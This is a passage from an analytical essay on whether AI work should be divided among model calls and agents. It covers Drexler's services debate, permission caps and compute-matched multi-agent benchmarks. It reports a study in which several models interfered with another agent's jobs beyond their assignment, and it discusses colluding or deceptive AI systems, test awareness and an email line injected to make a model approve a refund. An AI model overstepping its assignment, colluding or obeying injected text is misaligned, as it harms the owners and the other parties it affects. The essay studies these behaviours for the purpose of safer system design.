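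Several designs require a sub-agent's authority to stay within its parent's. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may send results to the user and to an internal destination. If the agent tries to create a formatting agent that can also send them to an outside web address, the system refuses before the new agent starts. L3M follows a similar rule, and Eisenach and colleagues prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that when an agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent's grant never exceeds the parent's.

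Budgets need extra care because they add up. Suppose the deciding call in the refund service could create five helpers, each allowed to make one $100 payment per order. No helper would exceed its parent's authority, but together they could pay $500 on one order. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of sub-agents working at the same time total no more than what the parent has left.

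The last case is a rule that exists only in the prompt. If the shop deletes the cap from the payment tool and instead tells the model never to refund more than $100, it has replaced a permission limit with an instruction. The model may well follow the instruction, perhaps every time, but nothing outside the model would stop a larger payment.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested how well models keep to an assignment that nothing enforces. Two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines. A written record assigned each agent its own release, but the platform also let it cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied three conditions:

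- whether the agents' reward depended on beating each other
- whether the harness listed actions against the other release as options
- whether the list stated what such an action would gain

No agent interfered when the harness left these actions off the list, even though the necessary tool was still available. With all three conditions present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18.

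Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this test and a second one involving a queue of security incidents. This is encouraging, though each condition had only 10 or 20 runs per model and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. Both models mostly explained their refusals by the harm or unfairness to the other agent, and only about 28% of the explanations mentioned whose resource it was. A model that refrains because of harm or unfairness might still break a rule when doing so seems harmless, for example by paying $110 to a deserving customer.

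Kanchi then added a check outside the model that refused any action on the other agent's incident. With Sonnet 4.5, interference in the security test fell from 27 of 40 runs to none, which was guaranteed because the check blocked the same actions that Kanchi counted as interference. A more informative result is that the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of the 40 runs without the check and in none with it. An agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get ahead in the queue, because that action was within its assignment.

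Kanchi argues that real organisations can't adjust permissions to every task, because assignments may change hourly while permissions change slowly. Many rules will therefore probably remain in prompts. Because these rules are still instructions, an owner should ignore them when estimating the worst that could happen.

### Broad knowledge, narrow responsibility

The reading call uses a model that could discuss contract law or write a sonnet, but the deployment makes it responsible only for filling in three fields. The broad knowledge in its weights still helps, because customers write in Portuguese, or sarcastically, or describe a hairline crack without using the word "damaged", and a model with narrow knowledge would misread some of their messages. Eric Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. After large language models arrived, he noted that a single technology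 now translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes code, and concluded that "General capabilities can support focused roles".

Later work that draws on Drexler's ideas breaks agency into four components: goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. People often divide these among themselves, as when a management consultant plans for the client's goals and the client carries out the plan. The refund service divides them too, though it is natural to picture an AI agent as having all four because a person usually does. Its goals come from the shop's refund policy, awareness comes from the reading call and the order record, planning happens in the deciding call, and the payment tool provides the capacity to act.

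Such designs are possible but may not work well. The same work warns that it may be hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it aims of its own, which could distort its plans. Drexler grants that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. A model given a narrow role also keeps its other abilities. The model making the reading call could still produce a plausible but false reason for a refund, and only the limits later in the system would contain the loss.

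Broad knowledge also makes it harder to work out what access a model call needs. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as the minimum necessary for an entity to do its stated job. An engineer can tell what a calculator program's job is from its code. The paper argues that a language model "represents all possible programs at once", and agents typically have access to all their tools whether or not the task needs them. Nobody can list everything a general model might need, but a narrow role defines the job, which makes the necessary access easier to identify. For example, a call that turns an email into three fields needs no tools.

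## The argument from general training to undivided deployment

A shop could build the refund service today. The case against it is that a rival who gives the whole job to one undivided model will sooner or later do it better and win the shop's customers. Written out, the argument from the first claim to the second has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General methods that use computation beat built-in human knowledge.
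2. Dividing a deployed system means building human knowledge into it.
3. A capable enough undivided system can reproduce anything that a divided one does.
4. Competition selects for task performance.
5. Therefore, competition displaces divided systems.

The first two premises together imply that a division eventually limits a system's performance. The third answers the claim that a division adds an ability that one model lacks, such as a critic's second look at a plan. The fourth turns a difference in performance into a prediction about which systems survive. This numbered version is reconstructed from the arguments of several AI safety researchers, most of whom were replying to Eric Drexler.

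### Drexler's services and the first replies

Safety researchers had mostly worried about a single agent that could do nearly all intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and would improve itself and pursue its own goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and together they can cover every task because one of the services develops new ones. He argued that a general agent would offer customers little that services could not, because customers want specific jobs done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability at once.

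He also argued that a general agent would still have to do everything the separate services do, and coordinate it all, so packing this into one opaque system hides the complexity without reducing it. Separate services also let developers constrain a system without understanding its internals, for example by restricting what information it receives or controlling what it retains from one task to the next.

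Drexler thought end-to-end training was compatible with modular systems, and expected developers to train components this way and then combine them. A system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component that models human behaviour more broadly could learn this from playgrounds. He asked what it would mean to train one system end to end for everything from witty conversation to driving, and what single objective would teach each task well. But he granted that if end-to-end training did scale to extremely broad abilities, at low cost and with good results, advanced systems might well lack separate parts that engineers could identify and test.

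In his 2019 summary of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the lesson of deep learning is that end-to-end approaches work better than structured ones wherever they are possible, as they already had in computer vision and language processing. He agreed that AI services would come first, because structured approaches need less computation, but he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it. Drexler replied by email that people think of such agents as more integrated or efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity".

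After this exchange, Shah separated two questions: whether future systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals of its own. He and Drexler disagreed about the first, but on the second Shah thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks. He also told another reader that he did not see his prediction as a reason to stop pursuing services. Shah therefore supports something like the argument's conclusion, but not the advice in the second claim.

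One reader asked why the services couldn't be trained together, so that a language service could learn from the errors of the translation and keyboard-correction services that rely on it. Shah broadly agreed, and said he rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. His main worry was that the services' shared representation would become harder for people to interpret, which is also a risk when a carmaker trains perception and planning jointly.

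Richard Ngo (2019) objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks split neatly into parts. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He added that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to merge services that need similar ones.

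The economist Robin Hanson quoted several of these passages from Ngo in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), but his excerpt omits Ngo's qualification that he is not arguing against modular AGI. Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, because nobody knows how the best cognitive structures work. His objection therefore does not apply to a system that learns its own division of work.

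### Later versions of the argument

Shah later refined his prediction, suggesting that for any task there is some level of data, model size and computation above which an end-to-end system outperforms a structured one, at least on the kinds of cases it was trained on. Below that level, the structured system usually does better. The level rises with the difficulty of the task, so at any given time structured systems lead on the hardest tasks. As resources grow, end-to-end systems take over those tasks, and people build structured systems for still harder ones. Shah says this idea is related to the bitter lesson but not the same.

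Suppose, as an invented example, that tasks come in levels of difficulty, that an end-to-end system needs 2ⁿ units of resources to win at level *n*, and that developers have 2ᵗ units in year *t*. In year 5, end-to-end systems win at levels 1 to 5, and structured systems still lead from level 6 upwards. Every structured system eventually loses its lead, but every year there are harder tasks on which some structured system leads. The conclusion that competition displaces divided systems could mean that each one is eventually displaced, or that eventually none are left. The second follows from the first only if there is a hardest task that anyone would pay for, which is an empirical question.

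Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, gave the boldest version of the argument in 2025. He wrote that, at the limit of capability, using several agents instead of one offers "zero alpha", whatever the task. Alpha is an investor's term for returns above those of the market. He said that the bitter lesson fully applies to multi-agent frameworks, because their designers awkwardly hard-code what training could better build into a single agent. He acknowledged that a multi-agent system with more computation may beat a more efficient single agent.

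Taken literally, zero advantage for several agents means that they perform as well as one, which gives nobody a reason to switch. Undivided systems would displace divided ones only if division had some disadvantage. Yudkowsky's remark about hard-coding identifies one, but only for divisions that people design by hand. His concession about computation also matters, because Sutton counted search among the general methods, and running many agents on a problem and keeping the best answer is a kind of search. A developer who adds agents as computation gets cheaper may therefore be following the bitter lesson.

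Any particular product is also far from the limit of unlimited capability, so a claim about that limit cannot establish which design is better now. A developer choosing a design this year needs to know whether this year's model does better on the task when it is deployed undivided.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, raised a different objection in 2022, in an imaginary dialogue with Drexler. He argued that if developers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack the core of intelligence and won't matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem. That problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Soares warned that his imaginary opponents might misrepresent the real people.

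This dilemma is a good reply to the claim that a narrow job description makes a general model harmless. In the refund service, each call uses the full model, so if the model had aims of its own, the deciding call would have them too. But Soares objects to division as a solution to alignment, which doesn't imply that the shop would be safer, or would serve its customers better, without the divisions. A badly aligned model that can pay $100 per order is still a smaller problem than one that can empty the account, provided the cap holds. Soares would presumably doubt that such limits would hold against a much more capable system, and logic alone can't settle whether they would.

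### How Drexler changed his view

In his 2019 report, Drexler considered question-answering systems that might want to deceive people, and asked what would stop them from colluding. He thought collusion would be fragile among many systems with different histories, information and roles, especially if each judged a case without remembering earlier ones and any one critic could expose a bad answer.

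Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. In his 2023 review of the report, Drexler conceded part of the point. Language models show how a single system can contain broad abilities, and he said this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his argument from complexity. He also thought people would probably build general agents.

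The concession also affects Drexler's complaint, elsewhere in the report, that critics pictured a unitary system and asked how to divide it, while real developers start with components and join them together. Someone who builds on a language model today does start with a unitary system, and so needs a reason to divide its work.

Drexler had already begun to supply one in his "open agency" model, in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them and help people choose, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. He stresses that the model specifies roles and relationships, not which systems fill them. Large, highly capable models could fill every role, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game. His model is for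 work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where he sees major drawbacks and no real gain in merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process.

Drexler's position therefore no longer depends on specialised models beating general ones, and his open agency is compatible with the first claim. He and his critics still disagree about whether people should design the roles. The first premise is relevant to that disagreement only if designing roles counts as building in human knowledge.

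### Which divisions build in human knowledge

Sutton's examples of built-in knowledge are beliefs about a problem, such as what makes a chess position strong. A prescribed step is very similar to such a belief. Martin's fixed plan, for instance, rested on a belief about how to write reports, so the second premise applies well to it.

It also fits many separated contexts. The refund shop gives its deciding call only three fields from the customer's email because someone believed those fields contain what matters. If a customer mentioned that the vase was a replacement for one that had also arrived broken, the deciding call would not receive that information.

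The $100 cap expresses how much the shop is willing to risk without an employee's agreement. Unlike the decision to read the email only once, it involves no theory of how to judge a refund. One way to tell these kinds of decision apart is to ask whether a more skilled model's results could prove the developer wrong. Better results could show that reading the email only once was a mistake, but they couldn't show that the shop was mistaken about what it had authorised, although the shop might decide to authorise more.

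Some permissions partly reflect beliefs about the task. A developer may withhold the command line from a coding agent because they think the work doesn't require it, but a better model might find a good use for it. A limit of twenty turns may reflect a guess about how long the job takes. Such guesses go out of date as prescribed steps do, so the bitter lesson gives developers a reason to revisit them, but not to grant access they would withhold even from a perfectly competent stranger.

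The argument is valid only if "built-in human knowledge" means the same thing in its first two premises. In the first, the phrase refers to beliefs about how to solve a problem. If in the second it also covers decisions about what an owner allows, the history of chess and speech recognition no longer supports the inference. This objection is about logic, so it would hold even if undivided models performed best on every test.

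The second premise also fails for divisions that a model learns. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects developers to train agents to cooperate. Training would then shape how the agents share the work, much as it shapes the inside of a network. Epoch AI thinks that large gains are limited to tasks whose parts need little shared context. It believes that most economically valuable tasks qualify, though it calls the proportion an open problem. Ngo's experience of writing his comments suggests the opposite. Only measurements on real tasks can show which view is closer to the truth, and the answer will probably differ between kinds of work.

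### Imitating a limit and being subject to one

The third premise, that an undivided system can reproduce whatever a divided one does, is plausible as a statement about ability. A capable model can draft a plan, criticise it and revise it in one long response. It can follow an instruction to pay no more than $100. If it can carry out every step of the divided refund service, it can produce the same refunds.

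Let *C* be the set of things the divided service can do and *A* the set of things the undivided system can do. The third premise amounts to saying that *A* contains all of *C*. Write *V* for the value of an outcome to the shop. Then two inequalities follow:

max V over A ≥ max V over C

min V over A ≤ min V over C

The premise that an undivided system keeps every option available to a divided one appeals to people who care about performance, because it implies that the undivided system's best possible performance is at least as good. It also implies that the undivided system's worst possible performance is at least as bad.

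Neither inequality describes how the system will behave. A very reliable model might stay close to its best and never approach its worst. Even if a system stays within a limit on its own, it is subject to that limit only if something outside it would stop it from going further.

Suppose the shop removes its cap and tells the model to behave as if the cap were still there. The shop has $200,000 in its account and handles 50,000 refunds a year. On one refund in a million, the model makes an error that empties the account. The chance of this in a given year is about 5%, so the expected loss is about $10,000 a year. With the cap in place, the same error costs at most $100, and the expected loss is about $5 a year. In almost every year the two systems would pay the same refunds, so nobody could tell from the records which one had the cap.

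The shop also couldn't establish by observation that the imitation was good enough. If a system commits no violations in *n* independent trials, its violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To be confident that the rate was below one in a million, the shop would have to watch about three million refunds without a violation, which would take 60 years. Kanchi found that two newer models never interfered in 100 runs, but by the same rule the rate could be as high as 3%, even if all the runs were alike. The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and a customer trying to trick the model will look for cases that don't. An engineer can check a cap by reading and testing the payment tool.

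An undivided model reads the whole email, so it may be influenced by a line that tells it to approve the refund, even if it is meant to ignore that line. The refund service avoids relying on the model to ignore it, because the call that decides the refund never receives the email. Independent exam marking works in much the same way, because the second examiner doesn't see the first examiner's mark and so doesn't have to try to ignore it.

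A limit on a model is only as good as its enforcement. If the model can edit the payment tool, or can reliably talk the employee into approving anything, the shop's cap depends largely on the model's compliance. Experiments are needed to find out how often capable models get around real limits. The answer depends on the particular safeguard or reviewer, and the third premise doesn't help to predict it. Even if Yudkowsky is completely right that several agents have no advantage over one at any task, there is still a difference between a model that doesn't overpay and one that can't.

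The third premise is also uncertain for today's models, even as a claim about ability. One model could in principle imitate a planner, a critic and a team of researchers, but it might lose track of the material or stick too closely to its first plan. Testing this requires comparing divided and undivided systems that are given equal amounts of computation.

### What buyers pay for

The fourth premise, that competition selects for task performance, is true only if buyers care about nothing else or if everything else they care about comes with performance. The refund shop cares about the quality of its refunds, but also about the worst possible loss and perhaps being able to explain a decision to an angry customer. If it values these things enough, it might buy a modular system even when an undivided one performs better.

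Suppose removing the cap would save the shop $5,000 a year, because large refunds would no longer wait for an employee. At the error rate of one in a million, the cap prevents about $10,000 of expected losses a year, so the shop should keep it. If a new model makes that error ten times less often, the cap prevents only about $1,000, and a shop that looks only at expected cost should remove it. The best version of the fourth premise, as applied to permissions, is that better models can make a limit less worthwhile, even though a limit is not a belief that could be proved wrong.

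A shop that would go bankrupt if it lost $200,000 might still keep the cap, but it might have removed the cap much earlier if the loss would fall on its bank or its customers.

Ngo argues that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, efficiency gives a company no reason to keep the chief executive. Whole organisations could then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and finds it more relevant than other threats. But shareholders may also want someone who can veto the advice or answer for it in court, and a person can do both without improving the advice. Whether shareholders will pay for this depends on markets and laws. Hanson answers Drexler's critics with evidence about why firms stay small.

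### A narrower argument

A weaker argument survives these objections. Developers write steps and choose contexts partly to make up for what a model can't yet do. Once an undivided model can do a task well enough, those steps stop helping and may start to hurt. Developers who compete mainly on performance at that task will then drop them, and probably add new ones for tasks that are still too hard. This argument is close to Shah's later view. The argument would be wrong if divided systems kept their lead at equal computation as models improved, or if training turned out to favour learned divisions over a single agent.

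The narrower argument doesn't extend to permissions or to limits that an owner sets as policy, because these were never meant to make up for a lack of skill. Someone who wants to remove them has to argue that they don't work or that they do more harm than they prevent. Either argument needs evidence about the limits, which a benchmark score for the undivided model would not provide.

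## Whether better models make divided work unnecessary

Developers mostly prescribe steps and separate contexts to get better results, so they can judge these divisions by running the same model with and without them. Such tests are easy to get wrong because five agents working on a question use roughly five times as much computation as one, and a model usually does better with more computation even if nobody divides the work. A compute-matched comparison avoids this problem by giving both systems the same amount of computation.

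### One call or several on the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single call with five multi-agent designs on questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the architect of a certain museum was born. They gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. In Sequential, the design closest to a single call, one call plans the steps, further calls carry them out in order, and a last call writes the answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and four steps, each step gets 250.

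They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single call to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single call's context, and *M* the messages that the agents pass on. The agents produce *M* from *C*, so *M* can't contain any information about *Y* that *C* lacks. In the notation of information theory, where I(Y; C) measures how much *C* reveals about *Y*:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

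Anyone who has *C* could write the same messages and then answer as the last agent would. The lowest possible error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*, so an undivided system that reasons ideally can do at least as well as a divided one.

The proof assumes that the single call makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long inputs and get distracted by irrelevant material, so a model may do better with a good summary than with the full text. The proof also ignores how much work reasoning takes. The digits of a 300-digit number determine whether it is prime, so a message from a colleague who has checked adds no information in this sense, but it saves a lot of work.

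Tran and Kiela ran the test with four models and two sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy for the single call and three of the divided designs. In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other before a judge chooses an answer. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge chooses one.

| Thinking-token budget | Single call | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
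|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The sequential and debate systems win clearly only at 100 tokens, where according to Tran and Kiela no system has room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single call has the best average, although debate comes within a point of it at the largest budgets. Debate narrows the gap partly by using more tokens, since the budget is a cap that systems don't have to reach. With a cap of 10,000 on one set of questions, a Qwen model used about 1,300 thinking tokens alone and about 4,100 in a debate.

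Some results favour division. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a thinking budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions and the single call scored 41.9%. The single call's score rose to 45.5% when the prompt asked the model to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. Google's interface treats the thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit, so the debate may also have used more computation than the budget suggests.

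The two approaches fail in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 of the harder questions with both a single call and Sequential, on a budget of 1,000. Both systems were right on 265 questions, only the single call on 124, and only Sequential on 72. Where only Sequential was right, its reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call's, and was much more likely to include the answer. Where only the single call was right, Sequential had often drifted away from the question. In 23 of those cases, the correct answer appeared in Sequential's reasoning but not in its final answer, a loss of the sort expected from the information argument. Picking the right system for every question would have scored 39%, against 33% for the single call alone, so Sequential's extra breadth did find some answers that the single call missed.

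To test the assumption that a model uses its context perfectly, Tran and Kiela damaged a model's reasoning text before it wrote its answer. The single call stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the words or replaced them with random ones, but Sequential overtook it at 70%. It is unclear what ordinary situation would do that much damage. They also tried adding irrelevant sentences, which seems closer to what happens when a model reads many documents, and the single call led throughout.

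They also ran several generations of Gemini with no cap on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, newer models improved both systems, and Sequential never became consistently better. On these questions, dividing the work had hardly any advantage for better models to remove.

### More agents or more samples

Many published comparisons are looser than this one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including Tran and Kiela's, and asked what resources each had allowed the single agent. Choi, Zhu and Li's *Debate or Vote* (2025) is a good example. In their debates, five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the results were:

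| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run of the model | 0.670 |
| Majority vote over five runs | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |

Debate beats a single run by 4.5 points but loses to the vote by about three. The vote counts the answers that the five debaters gave before they read each other's. The debate that followed used extra tokens and made the result worse.

The extra cost can be large. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and let *r* be the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call, with the question making up the rest. If each agent reads the others' latest answers in every round after the first, the debate costs as many tokens as this number of independent samples:

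KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the questions, this comes to 10 + 20 × ½ = 20. A vote over five samples would then be beating a debate that uses four times as much computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a rule for reading such studies. Researchers can claim a gain from communication only if the communicating agents beat a single-agent method that uses at least as much computation. They can rule out a gain if a single-agent method does as well with no more computation than the agents use.

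A simple model shows how reading other agents' answers could do harm. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer, and 10% of those who are right switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Agents that start at 67% improve, while agents that start at 85% get worse. The model unrealistically assumes that these rates don't depend on how many other agents are right, but it explains how the same debate could help a weak language model and harm a strong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran debates among copies of a small Llama model on a general knowledge and reasoning test. The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

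Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems beat a single run in 123 of the comparisons that also included repeated sampling. In 53 of these, they did not beat repeated sampling, though most of those 53 leads over a single run were small enough to be noise. Against all baselines that used sampling or a matched budget, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points behind on average. They trailed on average in eight of the nine studies and led by 2.0 points in the ninth, which compared systems at only roughly equal cost.

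These averages don't show how often extra agents help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and that one study supplies 180 of the 516 systems. Tran and Kiela's result also looks closer in the audit than their title suggests. Their divided designs trail by only 0.7 points on average, and they lead by 0.2 points if one leaves out Sequential, which the audit classes as a single long line of thought. Those figures include the 100-token budget, where division did best. The two approaches are nearly tied on accuracy, and the case against debate rests more on its cost.

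In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), since published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues looked for the point at which extra agents stop helping. They tested agents that use tools and gave the competing systems the same maximum number of iterations. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's summary, gains from extra agents level off once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The audit also extracted 18 comparisons on programming and command-line work from this study. Extra agents scored higher in five of them, but 4.2 points lower on average.

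A threshold like this supports the narrower argument that developers will drop divisions as models improve, because a better model passes 45% on more tasks. But whether a model passes 45% also depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that solves 90% of today's programming problems may solve only 20% of next year's, and extra agents might help again. This resembles Shah's prediction that structured systems keep their lead on whatever is hardest at the time. The 45% figure is also an average, and the audit suggests that agents are more useful for searches that can run in parallel than for plans in which each step depends on the last.

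### Splitting up the evidence

In most of these tests, every agent saw the same question. Separating contexts can do far more harm when each agent sees only part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found this with a task based on experiments about human groups, in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four facts that favour a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further facts that favour the right one. An agent that relies only on the facts it sees will probably choose the wrong candidate, but the group can find the right one by pooling its facts.

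The Llama agents chose correctly in 7.7% of cases when they voted without talking and in 18.2% when they debated, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. A single call that received all the facts was right in 92.5% of cases and used 777 tokens, compared with more than 23,000 for the debate. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned both of the further facts it had seen.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and stronger ones may share information better. But in a short trial of 50 cases, a somewhat larger reasoning model did just as badly when the facts were split, getting no cases right, although it got every case right when it had all the facts. These results are a good reason to put the relevant material into one call if it fits. They provide little evidence about material that is too long for one call, which the developer has to divide somehow.

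### Where structure still helps

Answering a question is a short task, but in tasks that take hundreds of actions, a harness also determines when to start again, what records to keep and which of them to show the model next. Some recent results suggest that even strong models benefit from help with these decisions.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested several agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. All the agents used OpenAI's Codex. The general agent used the same code and prompts for ARC-AGI-3, mazes and command-line tasks. The specialised agent had a harness made for ARC-AGI-3, which sorted observations by level and attempt, made the model keep a written account of how the game works, and controlled restarts. The harness supplied no extra facts about any game, so both agents had the same information. The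 general agent could organise its files in the same way, but it had to think of doing so.

Rodionov then moved one decision from the general agent to a script. The instructions already told the agent to reset the game after a "game over" and to avoid resetting otherwise. In the new version, the agent reported that the game was over, and the script reset the game and handed control back. The scores below combine the levels completed with the agent's efficiency compared with people.

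| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With scripted resets | Specialised harness | Share of the gap recovered by resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 34% |

Such a small change recovers a surprising share of the gap, between a third and three-fifths. The agent had the rule but evidently didn't always apply it well. This fits the argument that developers prescribe steps to make up for what a model can't yet do reliably.

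However, the comparison isn't compute-matched. Scripted resets tripled weighted token use with GPT-5.5 at high effort. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, they increased it by only 11%, for a gain of seven points, so extra computation may explain less of that gain. This is uncertain, because an agent that gets further in a game also has more left to play. Rodionov doesn't claim to separate better use of information from additional reasoning.

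The specialised harness's advantage over the general agent shrinks from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to seven with the strongest setting. But the strongest setting also leaves less room for improvement, because a score can't go above 100%. With GPT-5.5, the general agent missed 65 points and the harness recovered 28% of them. With the strongest setting, the general agent missed only nine, and the harness recovered 76%. Measured by the share of missed points recovered, structure became more useful. The remaining seven points are a modest gain in the average score, but they may matter a lot to someone who needs to eliminate nearly all failures.

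In one comparison, using a newer model helped more than using a specialised harness. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol with the general agent scored 77.3%, while GPT-5.5 with the specialised harness scored 71.1% and used almost four times as many weighted tokens. This fits Sutton's argument, but combining the newer model with the specialised harness worked better still.

Rodionov's mazes also provide evidence on whether models make perfect use of their context. In some runs, the agent completed seven tutorial mazes and then went straight on to the maze that counted. The tutorials lowered the score of GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort from 66.7% to 58.2%, although more relevant experience can't hurt an ideal reasoner. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score at the same effort from 63.3% to 65.7%, and had small, mixed effects when Sol ran at maximum effort. Newer models may therefore need less protection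 from earlier work in their context.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, measured the largest effect of a harness on a current model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. These scores aren't comparable with Rodionov's, because he used the 25 public games. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from how the harnesses used them. This shows that choosing what a model is given from one call to the next can still make a large difference, even for one of the strongest models available. The scores alone don't show how much of the difference came from extra computation, or that Astra would benefit from a planner and a critic.

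### Whether stronger models gain less

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a strong model, the builder, a small sample of questions about what characters in a story believe or want, and had it write a harness to help another model answer them. Five different builders did this for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini's from 76.1% to 87.1%.

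The stronger model gained less than half as many points, but again it had less to gain. The harnesses removed about 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 46% of Gemini's, which is a much smaller difference. The breakdown by question set is more informative:

| Question set | Gemini alone | Gemini with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 98% | 96% |

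Most of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where it had scored no better than chance. The harnesses made it slightly worse on the two sets it already handled best. A developer who adds steps to a task the model already does well therefore risks losing accuracy as well as money.

Qian and colleagues compared two models from different companies, so their study can't show what happens as a single model improves. Their harnesses also did more than divide the work. Many of the best ones used ordinary code to solve part of the task, and on BigToM the builders found rules that answered the questions almost without error. Such rules are the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warned about, though a model wrote them. If models can write and rewrite their own harnesses with little effort, an outdated harness is less of a problem than one that took a team of engineers a year to build.

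### Whether training can absorb a harness

A developer who finds that a harness helps could try to train the model to do the same thing without it. This partly happened with OpenAI's o3, which learned in programming contests to check a fast program against a slow one instead of relying on a procedure that engineers had written. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied when a model can learn to do a harness's work. They put a model in a harness, recorded its work, and trained a second model, the student, to reproduce the record and the answer on its own.

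They prove a limit using a problem about paths in a graph, such as whether one can drive from the station to the harbour on a map of one-way streets. In the harness, the model only has to determine whether a street leads from one given junction to another, which is very easy. The harness keeps a list of the junctions reached, queries the model about streets leading out of them, and adds any new junctions to the list. It stops when it reaches the harbour or has no more streets to check. On a map with *N* junctions, this takes at most N² queries.

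The student has to answer from the whole map after writing only a short chain of reasoning. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture holds, no student with a fixed number of layers can do this correctly for all maps, however well it is trained. The proof covers students that grow with the map, but only at a moderate (polynomial) rate.

The conjecture, written NL ⊄ TC⁰, is that some problems in NL are outside TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, this covers everything a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass. NL contains the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. The map problem is among the hardest in NL, so if such a circuit could solve it, the circuit could be adapted to solve every other problem in NL. Most complexity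 theorists doubt that such a circuit exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

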